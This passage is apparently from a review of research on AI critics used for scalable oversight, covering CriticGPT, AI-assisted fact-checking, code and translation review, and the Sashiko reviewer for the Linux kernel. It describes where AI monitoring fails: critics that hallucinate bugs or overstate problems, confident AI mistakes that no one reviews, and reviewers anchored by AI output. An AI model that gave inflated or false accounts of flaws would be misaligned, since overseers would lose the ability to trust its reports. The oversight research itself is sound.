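The researchers set the length modifier. Suppose one candidate quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another quotes four and has a score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher overall, 1.2 to 1.1, but raising the modifier to 0.2 puts the longer one ahead, 1.5 to 1.4. The paper's four settings produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages, and most of the results use the setting that produces four.

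An operator can therefore adjust the critic, without retraining it, to make a few comments that are usually right or to cover more problems and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for RLHF.

### A real security hole among weaker complaints

One of the paper's samples uses a question from an earlier study of whether people write less secure code when they have an AI assistant. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its full form and checks whether it starts with the characters "/safedir".

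CriticGPT flagged this check as insecure because a user could bypass it with a similarly named directory or a symlink (a file that redirects to another location). A reader can confirm the first problem in seconds, since `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` starts with the right characters and passes the check but is in a different directory. CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder, or a more robust method. `os.path.commonpath` would block similarly named directories but not symlinks, because it compares only the text of the paths and doesn't check where the file actually is.

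The rest of the critique is much weaker. One complaint is that the function opens files only for reading, which might ignore a need to write to them and could "create unintended vulnerabilities". The task didn't require writing to files, and read-only access is safer. Another is that printing error messages could expose sensitive details, which may matter on a public server but is a small point here. The critique ends with a demand that all of these issues be fixed, and its tone doesn't help a reader tell which ones to take seriously. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates everything except the security hole.

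Some false alarms are much harder to recognize. In another sample, CriticGPT reviewed encryption code written by a human programmer. According to its review, the code discards the authentication tag, which would let the recipient detect an altered message, and imports the encryption library under a name easily confused with that of an outdated, insecure library. The researchers note that at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug but don't indicate which. The comment about the tag is correct, so the one about the name is presumably false, but only a reader who knows Python's encryption libraries could work that out.

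### Results on inserted bugs

CriticGPT and a version of ChatGPT simply prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers came from ChatGPT's usual pool of raters and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per answer and could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

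McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and found that they fell short mainly because contractors working alone made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The models' lead therefore came partly from thoroughness, since making more comments gave them more chances to catch the planted bug.

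CriticGPT also had the advantage of having trained on bugs from the same process. This can't fully explain the models' better results, because ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors. The selection of bugs should also have counted against the models, since contractors were supposed to replace any bug that a model caught every time but had no such rule for bugs that were easy for people. It seems safe to conclude that the best models of 2024 found more inserted bugs than typical paid reviewers, though the researchers added that better human reviewers surely exist.

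Training also made a large difference. The researchers trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did, even when CriticGPT didn't use the search procedure.

To check that the inserted bugs had no obvious giveaway, the researchers also trained discriminators, models that only predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did better, which suggests that trivial clues were not enough to detect the bugs. But the discriminators' performance was a poor guide to how well critics would do. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

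The critiques here contained information that was missing from the discriminator's score, whereas on summaries the flaw score had carried information that was missing from the critiques. The result shows that a model's score is an unreliable guide to what the same kind of model can find when it has to write out its objections. It doesn't show that critics are better than discriminators overall, because these cases were chosen for the discriminator's failures, and a set chosen for the critics' failures might have shown the opposite. The discriminator also had the slightly different job of detecting tampering, and code that nobody has tampered with may still contain one of ChatGPT's own bugs.

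### Results on bugs that a person had already caught

The other test set contains bugs that ChatGPT made itself. The researchers collected answers that a rater had scored low and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem. They call these problems human-detected bugs. New raters, who could see the original description of the bug, then compared critiques of the code.

| Comparison on human-detected bugs | Share of comparisons won | 69% interval |
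|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human reviewer with CriticGPT against one without | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

These figures show how often raters gave one critique a better overall score than another. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% would mean no difference. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as the ones given here, but they would still exclude 50%. The figures don't measure the share of bugs caught, and they depend partly on a critique's length, style and number of nitpicks.

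CriticGPT's lead over people was much smaller on detected bugs than on inserted ones. One likely reason is that the detected bugs were easier for people. Raters judged human critiques comprehensive more often on detected bugs than on inserted ones, and they rated the inserted bugs as more severe.

The detected bugs arose naturally, but the test set includes only those that a rater had already noticed. This selection helps the human reviewers, because if one contractor caught a bug, another probably can too. So the comparison may understate CriticGPT's advantage over people, but it can't measure how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people overlook.

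Without the search procedure, CriticGPT did relatively better than ChatGPT on inserted bugs and relatively worse on detected ones, where it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on. If contractors rarely insert a certain kind of mistake, a critic earns little reward for mentioning it, and every extra comment risks a lower score for nitpicking.

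But ChatGPT had also received much more training. When the researchers gave a version of it an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT caught more of the detected bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The search procedure made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive on both kinds of bug. Overall, practice on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, but unevenly. The researchers don't list the kinds of error that CriticGPT learned to ignore.

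They suggested that models could insert more natural bugs than people do. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) avoided deliberate insertion altogether. They had coding agents add a feature to an existing code base and kept the cases in which the agent accidentally broke the software's tests. Models trained to repair software on these bugs did 2% better than models trained on other collections, with about half as many examples. This supports the suspicion that deliberate bugs are an imperfect substitute for accidental ones, although the models learned to fix bugs, not to explain them.

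### What people added to the critic

In the assisted condition, contractors started from a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but less often edited or added them, so the finished review was mostly CriticGPT's review with some comments removed.

Assisted reviewers wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They improved on CriticGPT by removing false alarms and nitpicks. On detected bugs, they made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of comprehensiveness, under any setting of the length modifier. People were useful here for checking comments, as the argument for critics predicts, but added little to the search for bugs.

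In about 60% of comparisons, contractors preferred a critique that another person had written with CriticGPT's help to one written without it. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), summarized this result by stating that people with its help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which makes it sound as though they judged the code better. The result is only indirect evidence that they understood the code any better, because most of the text in their critiques came from CriticGPT, and raters preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to human ones at about the same rate.

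It is also unclear how well the contractors filtered the comments. They removed enough false ones to lower the rate of false claims, but it stayed above the rate for people working alone, so reviewers with a critic were accepting some false claims that they probably wouldn't have made on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that hallucinated problems sometimes lead trainers to label answers wrongly, but it didn't publish how often.

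### False alarms, and no test on sound code

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both hallucinated bugs and raised nitpicks far more often than human reviewers did, though CriticGPT did so substantially less than ChatGPT. Human reviewers using CriticGPT had a rate between those of CriticGPT alone and humans alone. McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate for their method as "still quite high".

The measured hallucination rate is the share of critiques that contain at least one hallucinated bug, not the share of comments that are wrong. If each comment had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a critique with four comments would have a 34% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Human critiques were shorter, so part of the difference between people and models comes from length. Raters also agreed less about whether a critique contained a hallucination or a nitpick than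 about whether it mentioned the known bug, so the figures for false alarms are less reliable than those for bugs caught.

A more serious gap is that both test sets contain only faulty code, so the study can't measure how often CriticGPT would object to a correct program (its false-positive rate). This gap matters more because the search procedure forces every candidate critique to start with a quotation from the code, which means CriticGPT in its usual configuration can't return an empty critique. It could in principle quote a line and approve of it, but its training had rewarded it for pointing out problems.

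More recent studies have included correct code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a small model write solutions to short programming exercises and kept those that passed the tests the model could see. Of these, 110 failed a set of hidden tests and were labeled defective, and 150 that passed were used as the correct sample. An auditor model from another company read each program eight times. On average, it flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once.

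If one program in ten were defective, only about 17% of the programs flagged in those eight readings would be defective. Pooling twenty readings by three families of models raised the share of defective programs flagged to 48.2%, but it also raised the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0%, so the 17% would fall to 13%. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off with CriticGPT, but here we can see how often correct programs are flagged.

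The recall is low partly because these bugs had already survived one set of tests. Many of the missed ones may also not have been bugs in any useful sense. Two model raters judged that the written instructions didn't specify what the hidden tests required for 44 of the 57 defective programs that all three families missed. Recall also depended on the auditor's own instructions. After Dong added one sentence asking it to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, up from 10. It also seemed to flag more correct programs, by 12.5 percentage points, though the sample was too small to be sure.

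Models find fault even more readily when they are asked to fix code. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,512 correct programs to debug. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the four frontier models they tested, left 48.0% of the programs unchanged and broke 9.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left only 31.0% unchanged. A request to debug a program implies that it has a bug, so a critic asked a neutral question might well object less often.

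The same study tested whether training only on faulty programs encourages this habit, a question directly relevant to CriticGPT's method. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for repairs that passed the tests, the share of correct programs it left alone fell from 30.6% to 19.3%. When they also rewarded it for changing only the lines that needed changing, the share rose to 48.0%, although the model was still trained only on faulty programs. The habit therefore depends on whether the reward penalizes needless objections. CriticGPT's reward did to some extent, because contractors marked critiques down for fake problems and nitpicks, and its training data included unmodified answers. So CriticGPT may have been more restrained than a model trained only to pass tests, but no published figure establishes whether it was.

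Models' objections to correct code can look quite professional. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts them into demands for efficiency that nobody asked for, worries about rounding that the requirements don't support, and false claims that a loop stops one step too early or too late.

### Problems in answers rated "flawless"

One experiment with CriticGPT looked for natural flaws that nobody had noticed. The researchers had CriticGPT, without the search procedure, critique a large share of the answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks didn't involve code, so they were unlike those CriticGPT was trained on. Whenever the critique identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the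 answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that CriticGPT made people four times as likely to find a hidden flaw. The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT had claimed a problem, while the 6% appears to refer to "flawless" answers in general. If contractors simply rated 1,000 "flawless" answers a second time, they would mark down 60. If CriticGPT flagged 400 of those answers, contractors would mark down 96, but if it flagged 100, they would mark down only 24. CriticGPT has to flag a quarter of the answers to match the second rating, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how many it flagged. Even if it flagged fewer, it could still save labour, because contractors would have fewer answers to review for each problem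 they found.

The contractors in the 24% group had also just read an argument that the answer was bad. Some may have seen a real flaw they would otherwise have missed, and others may have accepted a false one. Nobody with more expertise checked which of the lowered ratings were right. In a fairer test, another group would review the same flagged answers without the critiques, and experts would then judge the answers on which the groups disagreed.

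Even so, this is some of the best evidence in the study that critics can help with real work, because nobody had planted these flaws and somebody had already approved the answers. By the paper's count, the critic found hundreds of errors in them. The result also gives a rough idea of how CriticGPT performs on work that people think is sound. In about three out of four cases, the reviewer didn't confirm a serious problem, though some of those critiques may have raised valid minor points. When the researchers started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores, they found more problems and fewer hallucinations.

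### Choosing between two contest solutions

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured the quality of critiques, on the assumption that better critiques lead to better judgements. One experiment measured the judgements directly and found no significant benefit from critiques. The researchers collected difficult problems like those in programming contests, where tests can establish whether a solution is correct. For each problem, they had ChatGPT generate solutions until one had passed the tests and one had failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Some saw a critique of each solution and others saw none.

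Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so they needed help, but any difference the critiques made was small and within the noise. This was the only experiment in the paper in which people had to judge a correct program alongside a faulty one. If a critic raises a plausible objection to both, the reader is no closer to knowing which to choose, even if the critic finds many real bugs. On the other test sets, such false alarms would have lowered the critic's preference ratings somewhat but would never have led anyone to reject correct code.

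McAleese and colleagues blame the unequal amounts of computation. They needed problems that were hard for people to judge in 20 minutes. ChatGPT rarely solved such problems, so it needed many attempts to produce a single passing solution. The critic got only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs that remained. They used an early critic without the search procedure and didn't investigate whether more computation would have helped.

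This explanation is plausible but untested, and other features of the set-up could have hidden a benefit. Contractors couldn't run the code, so if a critique named an input on which the program fails, they would have had to trace the program by hand to check it. In the main experiments, they could have run the program on that input and known within a minute. More recent work suggests that critics can help on problems like these when the reader is another model. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic trained against test results reduced a coding model's errors on a sample of 250 programming problems.

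If McAleese and colleagues are right about the cause, the result matters more now than it did in 2024. In ordinary RLHF at the time, ChatGPT wrote an answer in a single attempt, and a single critique was a fair match for it. A system that tries many solutions and submits the best has already discarded the failures that were easy to detect, so a quick critique will tend to miss the remaining errors too. To find anything useful, a critic of such a system would probably need a comparable amount of computation, or tools, such as one for running the code.

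## Experiments on whether human reviewers judge better with AI help

Contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help, but its critiques made no measurable difference when the contractors had to pick the correct one of two programs. Other experiments have also scored people's judgements, and their results depend on what the researchers compare the assisted people with.

The alternatives to an assisted human are the human alone, the critic alone, and a rule that sends each case to whichever of the two is more reliable on it. Suppose a person judges 70% of cases correctly alone and 80% with a critic's help, while the critic alone judges 85% correctly. The help improves the person's judgment, but the critic alone is still more accurate. If the critic makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low, a rule that sends those cases to the unassisted person and leaves the rest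 to the critic might reach 88%.

### Fact-checking sentences written by Gemini

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made all three comparisons at Google DeepMind. They asked people whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024, so any errors were natural. Three specially trained raters had already checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The participants could search the web and came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, which had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

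The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, and it predicted fairly well how often the assistant was right.

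On its own, the assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people working without help averaged 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of several people raised this to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%), still below the assistant's accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. When the researchers used human verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the assistant alone (p = 0.012).

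The gain from routing is easy to calculate:

gain over the AI alone = share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases).

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Routing can therefore help even when people are worse judges overall, if the AI's confidence can be used to identify cases that people judge better than the AI does. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

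Routing also means that no one reviews the AI's confident mistakes. The published accuracies imply that the assistant got about 236 sentences wrong, and that about 125 of these were among the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed under this rule. These are the worrying cases for oversight, and better human reviewers can't correct them unless someone changes the rule.

### Showing people the evidence or the verdict

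The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 hard sentences. They divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. One of these nine, the debate group, saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
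|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One of the paper's charts gives 69.3% for people without help, but 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

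People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did much better than similar people without help when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The drop when it was wrong shows over-reliance. Jain and colleagues also found significant over-reliance when they added the confidence score to this display, and when they showed only a verdict with its confidence score. Showing a verdict alone lowered accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong, but not significantly.

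The quotations worked better because they helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, by 6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 11 points, converted from the paper's regression estimate). With nine comparisons, one result this strong (p = 0.023) could be chance.

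In a follow-up, the researchers gave the quotations to 264 people and combined their majority verdicts with the assistant's confident ones, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This seemed to confirm the benefit, but the comparison was with unassisted verdicts from the first wave, and many participants had since had practice. In a third wave, unassisted people averaged 74.1% on the hard sentences, almost the same as the 75.1% that people with quotations had averaged in the follow-up. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the confidence score, averaged 70.0%, significantly worse than people without help (p = 0.004).

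The benefit of routing lasted as people improved, but the benefit of assistance did not. In the third wave, routing reached 90.3% with majority verdicts from people who had no assistance, 90.5% when people saw the quotations, and 88.9% when they saw everything. When people rated every sentence themselves, they did not outperform the assistant working alone, even with help.

Jain and colleagues also offered people a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the assistant's verdicts. Every kind of assistance made people slower.

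These results come mostly from sentences the assistant was unsure about, so they don't show that a critic should always withhold its conclusions. When the assistant was more confident, some fuller displays helped people more than the quotations did, although the assistant alone still did better. For a critic of code, the closest equivalent to a quotation might be a failing test without the critic's diagnosis, but this study doesn't show whether that would work as well.

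### Professional developers with a review from ChatGPT

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. They took six programs, each with a Java and a Python version, and injected 48 issues across the twelve versions. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and included a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The developers could run the code and its tests.

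The experiment produced 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

1. The developer reviewed the program without help.
2. The developer started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then used GPT-4, and could delete, edit or add comments.
3. The developer started from a review that identified every injected issue. The researchers had written it themselves, but told developers it was automatic.

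The third condition simulates a critic that finds every flaw and raises no false alarms, which shows what people would do with a far better tool.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

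ChatGPT's review added about four issues to the final list (95% interval roughly 2 to 7) but didn't help developers find more of the injected ones. The estimated odds of finding an injected issue were the same with and without the review, but the 95% interval runs from half the odds to twice the odds. A developer who would find half of the injected issues alone could therefore find anywhere from a third to two-thirds of them with the review.

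Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review helped with low-severity issues but not high-severity ones. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two developers from outside the study gave the injected issues an average of 2.2, the other issues that unassisted developers found 1.8, and the other issues ChatGPT found 1.6. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. But the two raters' agreement was modest, and most of the injected issues were problems like duplicated code and poor documentation, so the experiment provides little evidence about bugs that would cause real damage.

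The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. There was no sign that a complete and correct review saved time, probably because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. If that holds for larger programs, a better critic would improve what reviewers find more than how fast they work.

Developers who were given ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it had flagged, while unassisted developers tended to find problems in different places from one another. The average review covered a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but across all the reviews, unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines and those with ChatGPT's review on 371. The researchers recorded which lines each review commented on but not everything a developer read, so it is unclear whether assisted developers looked only at the flagged lines.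 A team that gives several reviewers the same AI review may lose some of the benefit of having several reviewers.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer finishes. That would let reviewers look for problems without being steered by it, but the experiment didn't test this order. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much, although Tufano and colleagues warn that it may be too small and call for replications.

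### Accepted false alarms and missed flaws

Reviewers who rely too much on an AI critic accept its false comments, or miss real flaws because they assume the critic would have flagged them. Researchers can measure the first error by planting false comments and counting how many of them reviewers accept. Missed flaws are harder to attribute to the critic, because people also miss flaws when they work alone.

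If r is the critic's recall, k the share of its correct comments that the reviewer keeps, and m the share of the remaining flaws that the reviewer finds independently, then

share of flaws found with help = r × k + (1 − r) × m.

In the code experiment, ChatGPT reported 42% of the injected issues on average, and developers kept 89% of everything it reported. The final share of injected issues found was about 50%, so developers must have found only about 14 to 22% of those ChatGPT missed. The lower figure assumes they kept all of its correct comments, and the higher figure assumes they kept 89% of them. This low rate suggests that developers stopped searching, but ChatGPT may also have missed the hardest issues, which people would have missed without it too. To tell, we would need to know how often unassisted developers found those issues.

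A test for missed flaws therefore needs known flaws that the critic doesn't report, and an unassisted group that reviews the same work. Counting the comments people accept or asking which of two reviews they prefer can't detect this harm. The complete review in the code experiment can't detect it either, because it mentioned every injected issue. Jain and colleagues had an unassisted group, but their figures for cases where the AI was wrong combine accurate sentences that it rejected with inaccurate ones that it approved. An explicit verdict of "accurate" may also reassure people more than a critic's silence does.

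Reviewers could miss many problems if they assume that code is fine wherever the AI has made no comment. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes, but identified only 10% of the quality issues that the humans had reported. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported anything worth mentioning. This is only one person's opinion, but an experiment should test whether reviewers behave this way.

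### Translators who kept searching

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested AI help directly in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, where professional translators marked errors in German translations and scored each translation. With assistance, the translators started from errors marked by a GPT-4-based system. The researchers also corrupted some translations and deliberately left the corrupted passages unmarked.

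Assisted translators marked 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for unassisted ones, so they seemed to keep searching even where the system had marked nothing. But they scored the corrupted version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without assistance. Apparently, people can mark a flaw without lowering their overall score. Some corruptions were also glaring, such as changing "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". A translator who notices an error like that may still miss a subtle change of meaning.

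*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers accept false error reports. Professional translators edited existing lists of errors without knowing whether a person or a machine had made the lists. In two documents, the researchers added fake errors that marked correct words as serious mistakes. Translators kept 12.8% of the fake errors in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Most translators kept a smaller share than these averages, but one kept 78.8%, so a low average doesn't rule out a few reviewers who accept most false reports.

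Riley and colleagues gave translators lists of errors found by AI systems. On average, the translators deleted more than a quarter of the listed errors and added far more of their own than the systems had found. In nearly every comparison, their annotations were closer to a reference made by other people when they started from an AI list than when they started from nothing. Starting from a list also took slightly less time. These results are encouraging evidence that AI help can improve judgement, but the translators did such work regularly, and closer agreement is only an indirect sign of accuracy.

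Help can be useful even without explanations. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in texts that 24 professional translators were correcting. Translators who saw suspicious words highlighted, with no explanation of what might be wrong, corrected 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than those without highlights. Most translators who had highlights nevertheless said these hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed. Each condition had only three translators per language, so individual differences could account for much of the improvement.

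That mismatch matters for studies that collect only opinions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), for example, reports that developers at a Swedish company generally preferred AI-led reviews to asking an AI for help on demand. Their preference may predict whether they would use the tool, but not whether they would catch more bugs with it.

### Anchoring and the loss of independent judgement

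*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes automation bias from anchoring. Automation bias is accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring is people's tendency to agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, and it can occur even where there is no objectively right answer.

The largest experiment on anchoring covered here is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered study of 410 people who labelled text on subjective questions. People who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them, which moved the distribution of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Because the questions were subjective, we can't call the changed labels mistakes. But when the researchers used those labels to grade models, some scores rose by up to 0.56 on a scale from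 0 to 1. A model graded on labels it has influenced will look better than it would to independent judges.

Anchoring may also make reviewers' judgments less independent, so that several reviewers provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to establish an effect, and the original spread might have been noise, but agreement among people who have read the same critique is weak evidence that they are right.

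### How far these experiments go

The clearest findings across the experiments are that people keep much of what an AI gives them and that its help saves little time at best. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study took 52 seconds per passage with help and 58 without it. Their time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because the AI had marked most of the errors.

AI help that reviewers didn't ask for can slow them down. In a randomized trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), engineers took longer to review code when they saw AI-written fixes for their comments, because they felt obliged to check the fixes. Hiding the fixes behind a link removed the slowdown. The trial tested suggested fixes rather than critiques, but reviewers have to check critiques too.

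The experiments had mixed results on whether people stop looking for errors once they have the AI's list. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found few of the issues it had missed, while professional translators added many errors to the AI's lists. The translators may have done so because they mark errors for a living, or because a translator has to read every sentence, while a developer can skim a function that looks ordinary. None of the studies varied training and task separately. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code, especially less experienced ones.

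The AI systems in the main experiments were built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so the error rates are out of date. A current critic would miss less, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice, and reviewers who rarely find it wrong might check less carefully. As with the toy tasks, the researchers could determine the right answers, so the experiments can't show how well people would judge work that no available expert could check.

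## Tests on real repositories: known defects and bugs nobody had found

Large software projects keep a record of each code change, the discussion that led to its approval, and the fix if the change turned out to contain a bug. These records allow retrospective tests, in which researchers take a buggy change that people reviewed and merged (accepted into the shared code), show a critic only the original change, and see whether the critic reports the bug. In a prospective test, the critic searches the current code, and the project's maintainers decide whether each report is right.

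### Replaying old mistakes

A retrospective test can use bugs that developers introduced in their normal work and that their reviewers missed. These are closer to the case that matters for oversight than the inserted or already detected bugs used with CriticGPT. Artificial bugs can also make a critic look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models that review hardware designs written as code, found that using synthetic bugs hid some of the models' misses, and it recommends using real defects where possible.

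The critic also needs to see the change that originally introduced the bug. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, observe that existing security benchmarks mostly reconstruct this change by reversing the later fix. A reversed fix is a small change that only adds the bug, while the original change may have added a whole feature with the bug in one small part of it.

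Retrospective tests have their own weaknesses. The set still includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. The fix may be in the critic's training data, in which case the critic could recognize the bug from memory. And if the critic reports a real bug that isn't on the list, a strict scorer will count it as a false alarm. This can have a large effect on precision:

measured precision = true precision × share of correct comments that concern listed flaws.

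If 80% of a critic's comments are correct but only one correct comment in ten concerns a listed flaw, its measured precision is 8%.

### Sashiko's test on the Linux kernel

Sashiko is an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Roman Gushchin of Google announced it in March 2026. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review patches, the changes that kernel developers propose on mailing lists. According to its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, it goes over each patch seven times, looking for different kinds of problem, such as memory errors, security holes and conflicts between code running at the same time. Later stages merge duplicates, drop concerns that the code contradicts, estimate the severity of the rest and write the review as an email.

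Linux kernel developers who fix a bug can name the change that caused it in a line that begins with "Fixes:". In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering them, to test Sashiko. It found 53% of them (the documentation gives 53.6%). With 1,000 bugs, the random error is about 3 percentage points either way.

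Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, so they would score zero on this test however good they were. The documentation's conclusion that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level therefore doesn't follow. Suppose developers submit 100 bugs and reviewers catch 80. Sashiko's score suggests that it would find about 11 of the 20 they missed, but we can't tell how many it would find of the 80 they caught. The test is still useful for judging a critic that works alongside human reviewers, because those 11 extra bugs are the benefit of adding it.

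The 53% may still overstate or understate the share of bugs Sashiko will find in future use. Gushchin reports that the score was in the low 30s a couple of months earlier and rose with better models, prompts and procedures. He doesn't mention a separate set of bugs for the final measurement, so the developers may have partly fitted the system to the test. But some bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, so even an ideal reviewer wouldn't score 100%. Sashiko's output also varies, so it may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next.

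The test can't measure how often Sashiko objects to sound code, because nobody has certified any kernel patches as free of bugs. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" (recorded changes). Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, replied to the announcement (2026) that he doubted the kernel had any and that his own commits certainly weren't perfect.

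### Why kernel developers disagree about the noise

The only figures for Sashiko's false alarms are informal. The documentation puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false alarms as a grey zone. Developers who receive the reviews have given less favourable estimates. In an email of 24 March 2026, Stoakes judged that roughly half of the individual comments had some validity. In an exchange with Andrew Morton (2026), Matthew Brost gave a similar average for graphics code, but added that even the wrong comments usually helped to question assumptions in the patch.

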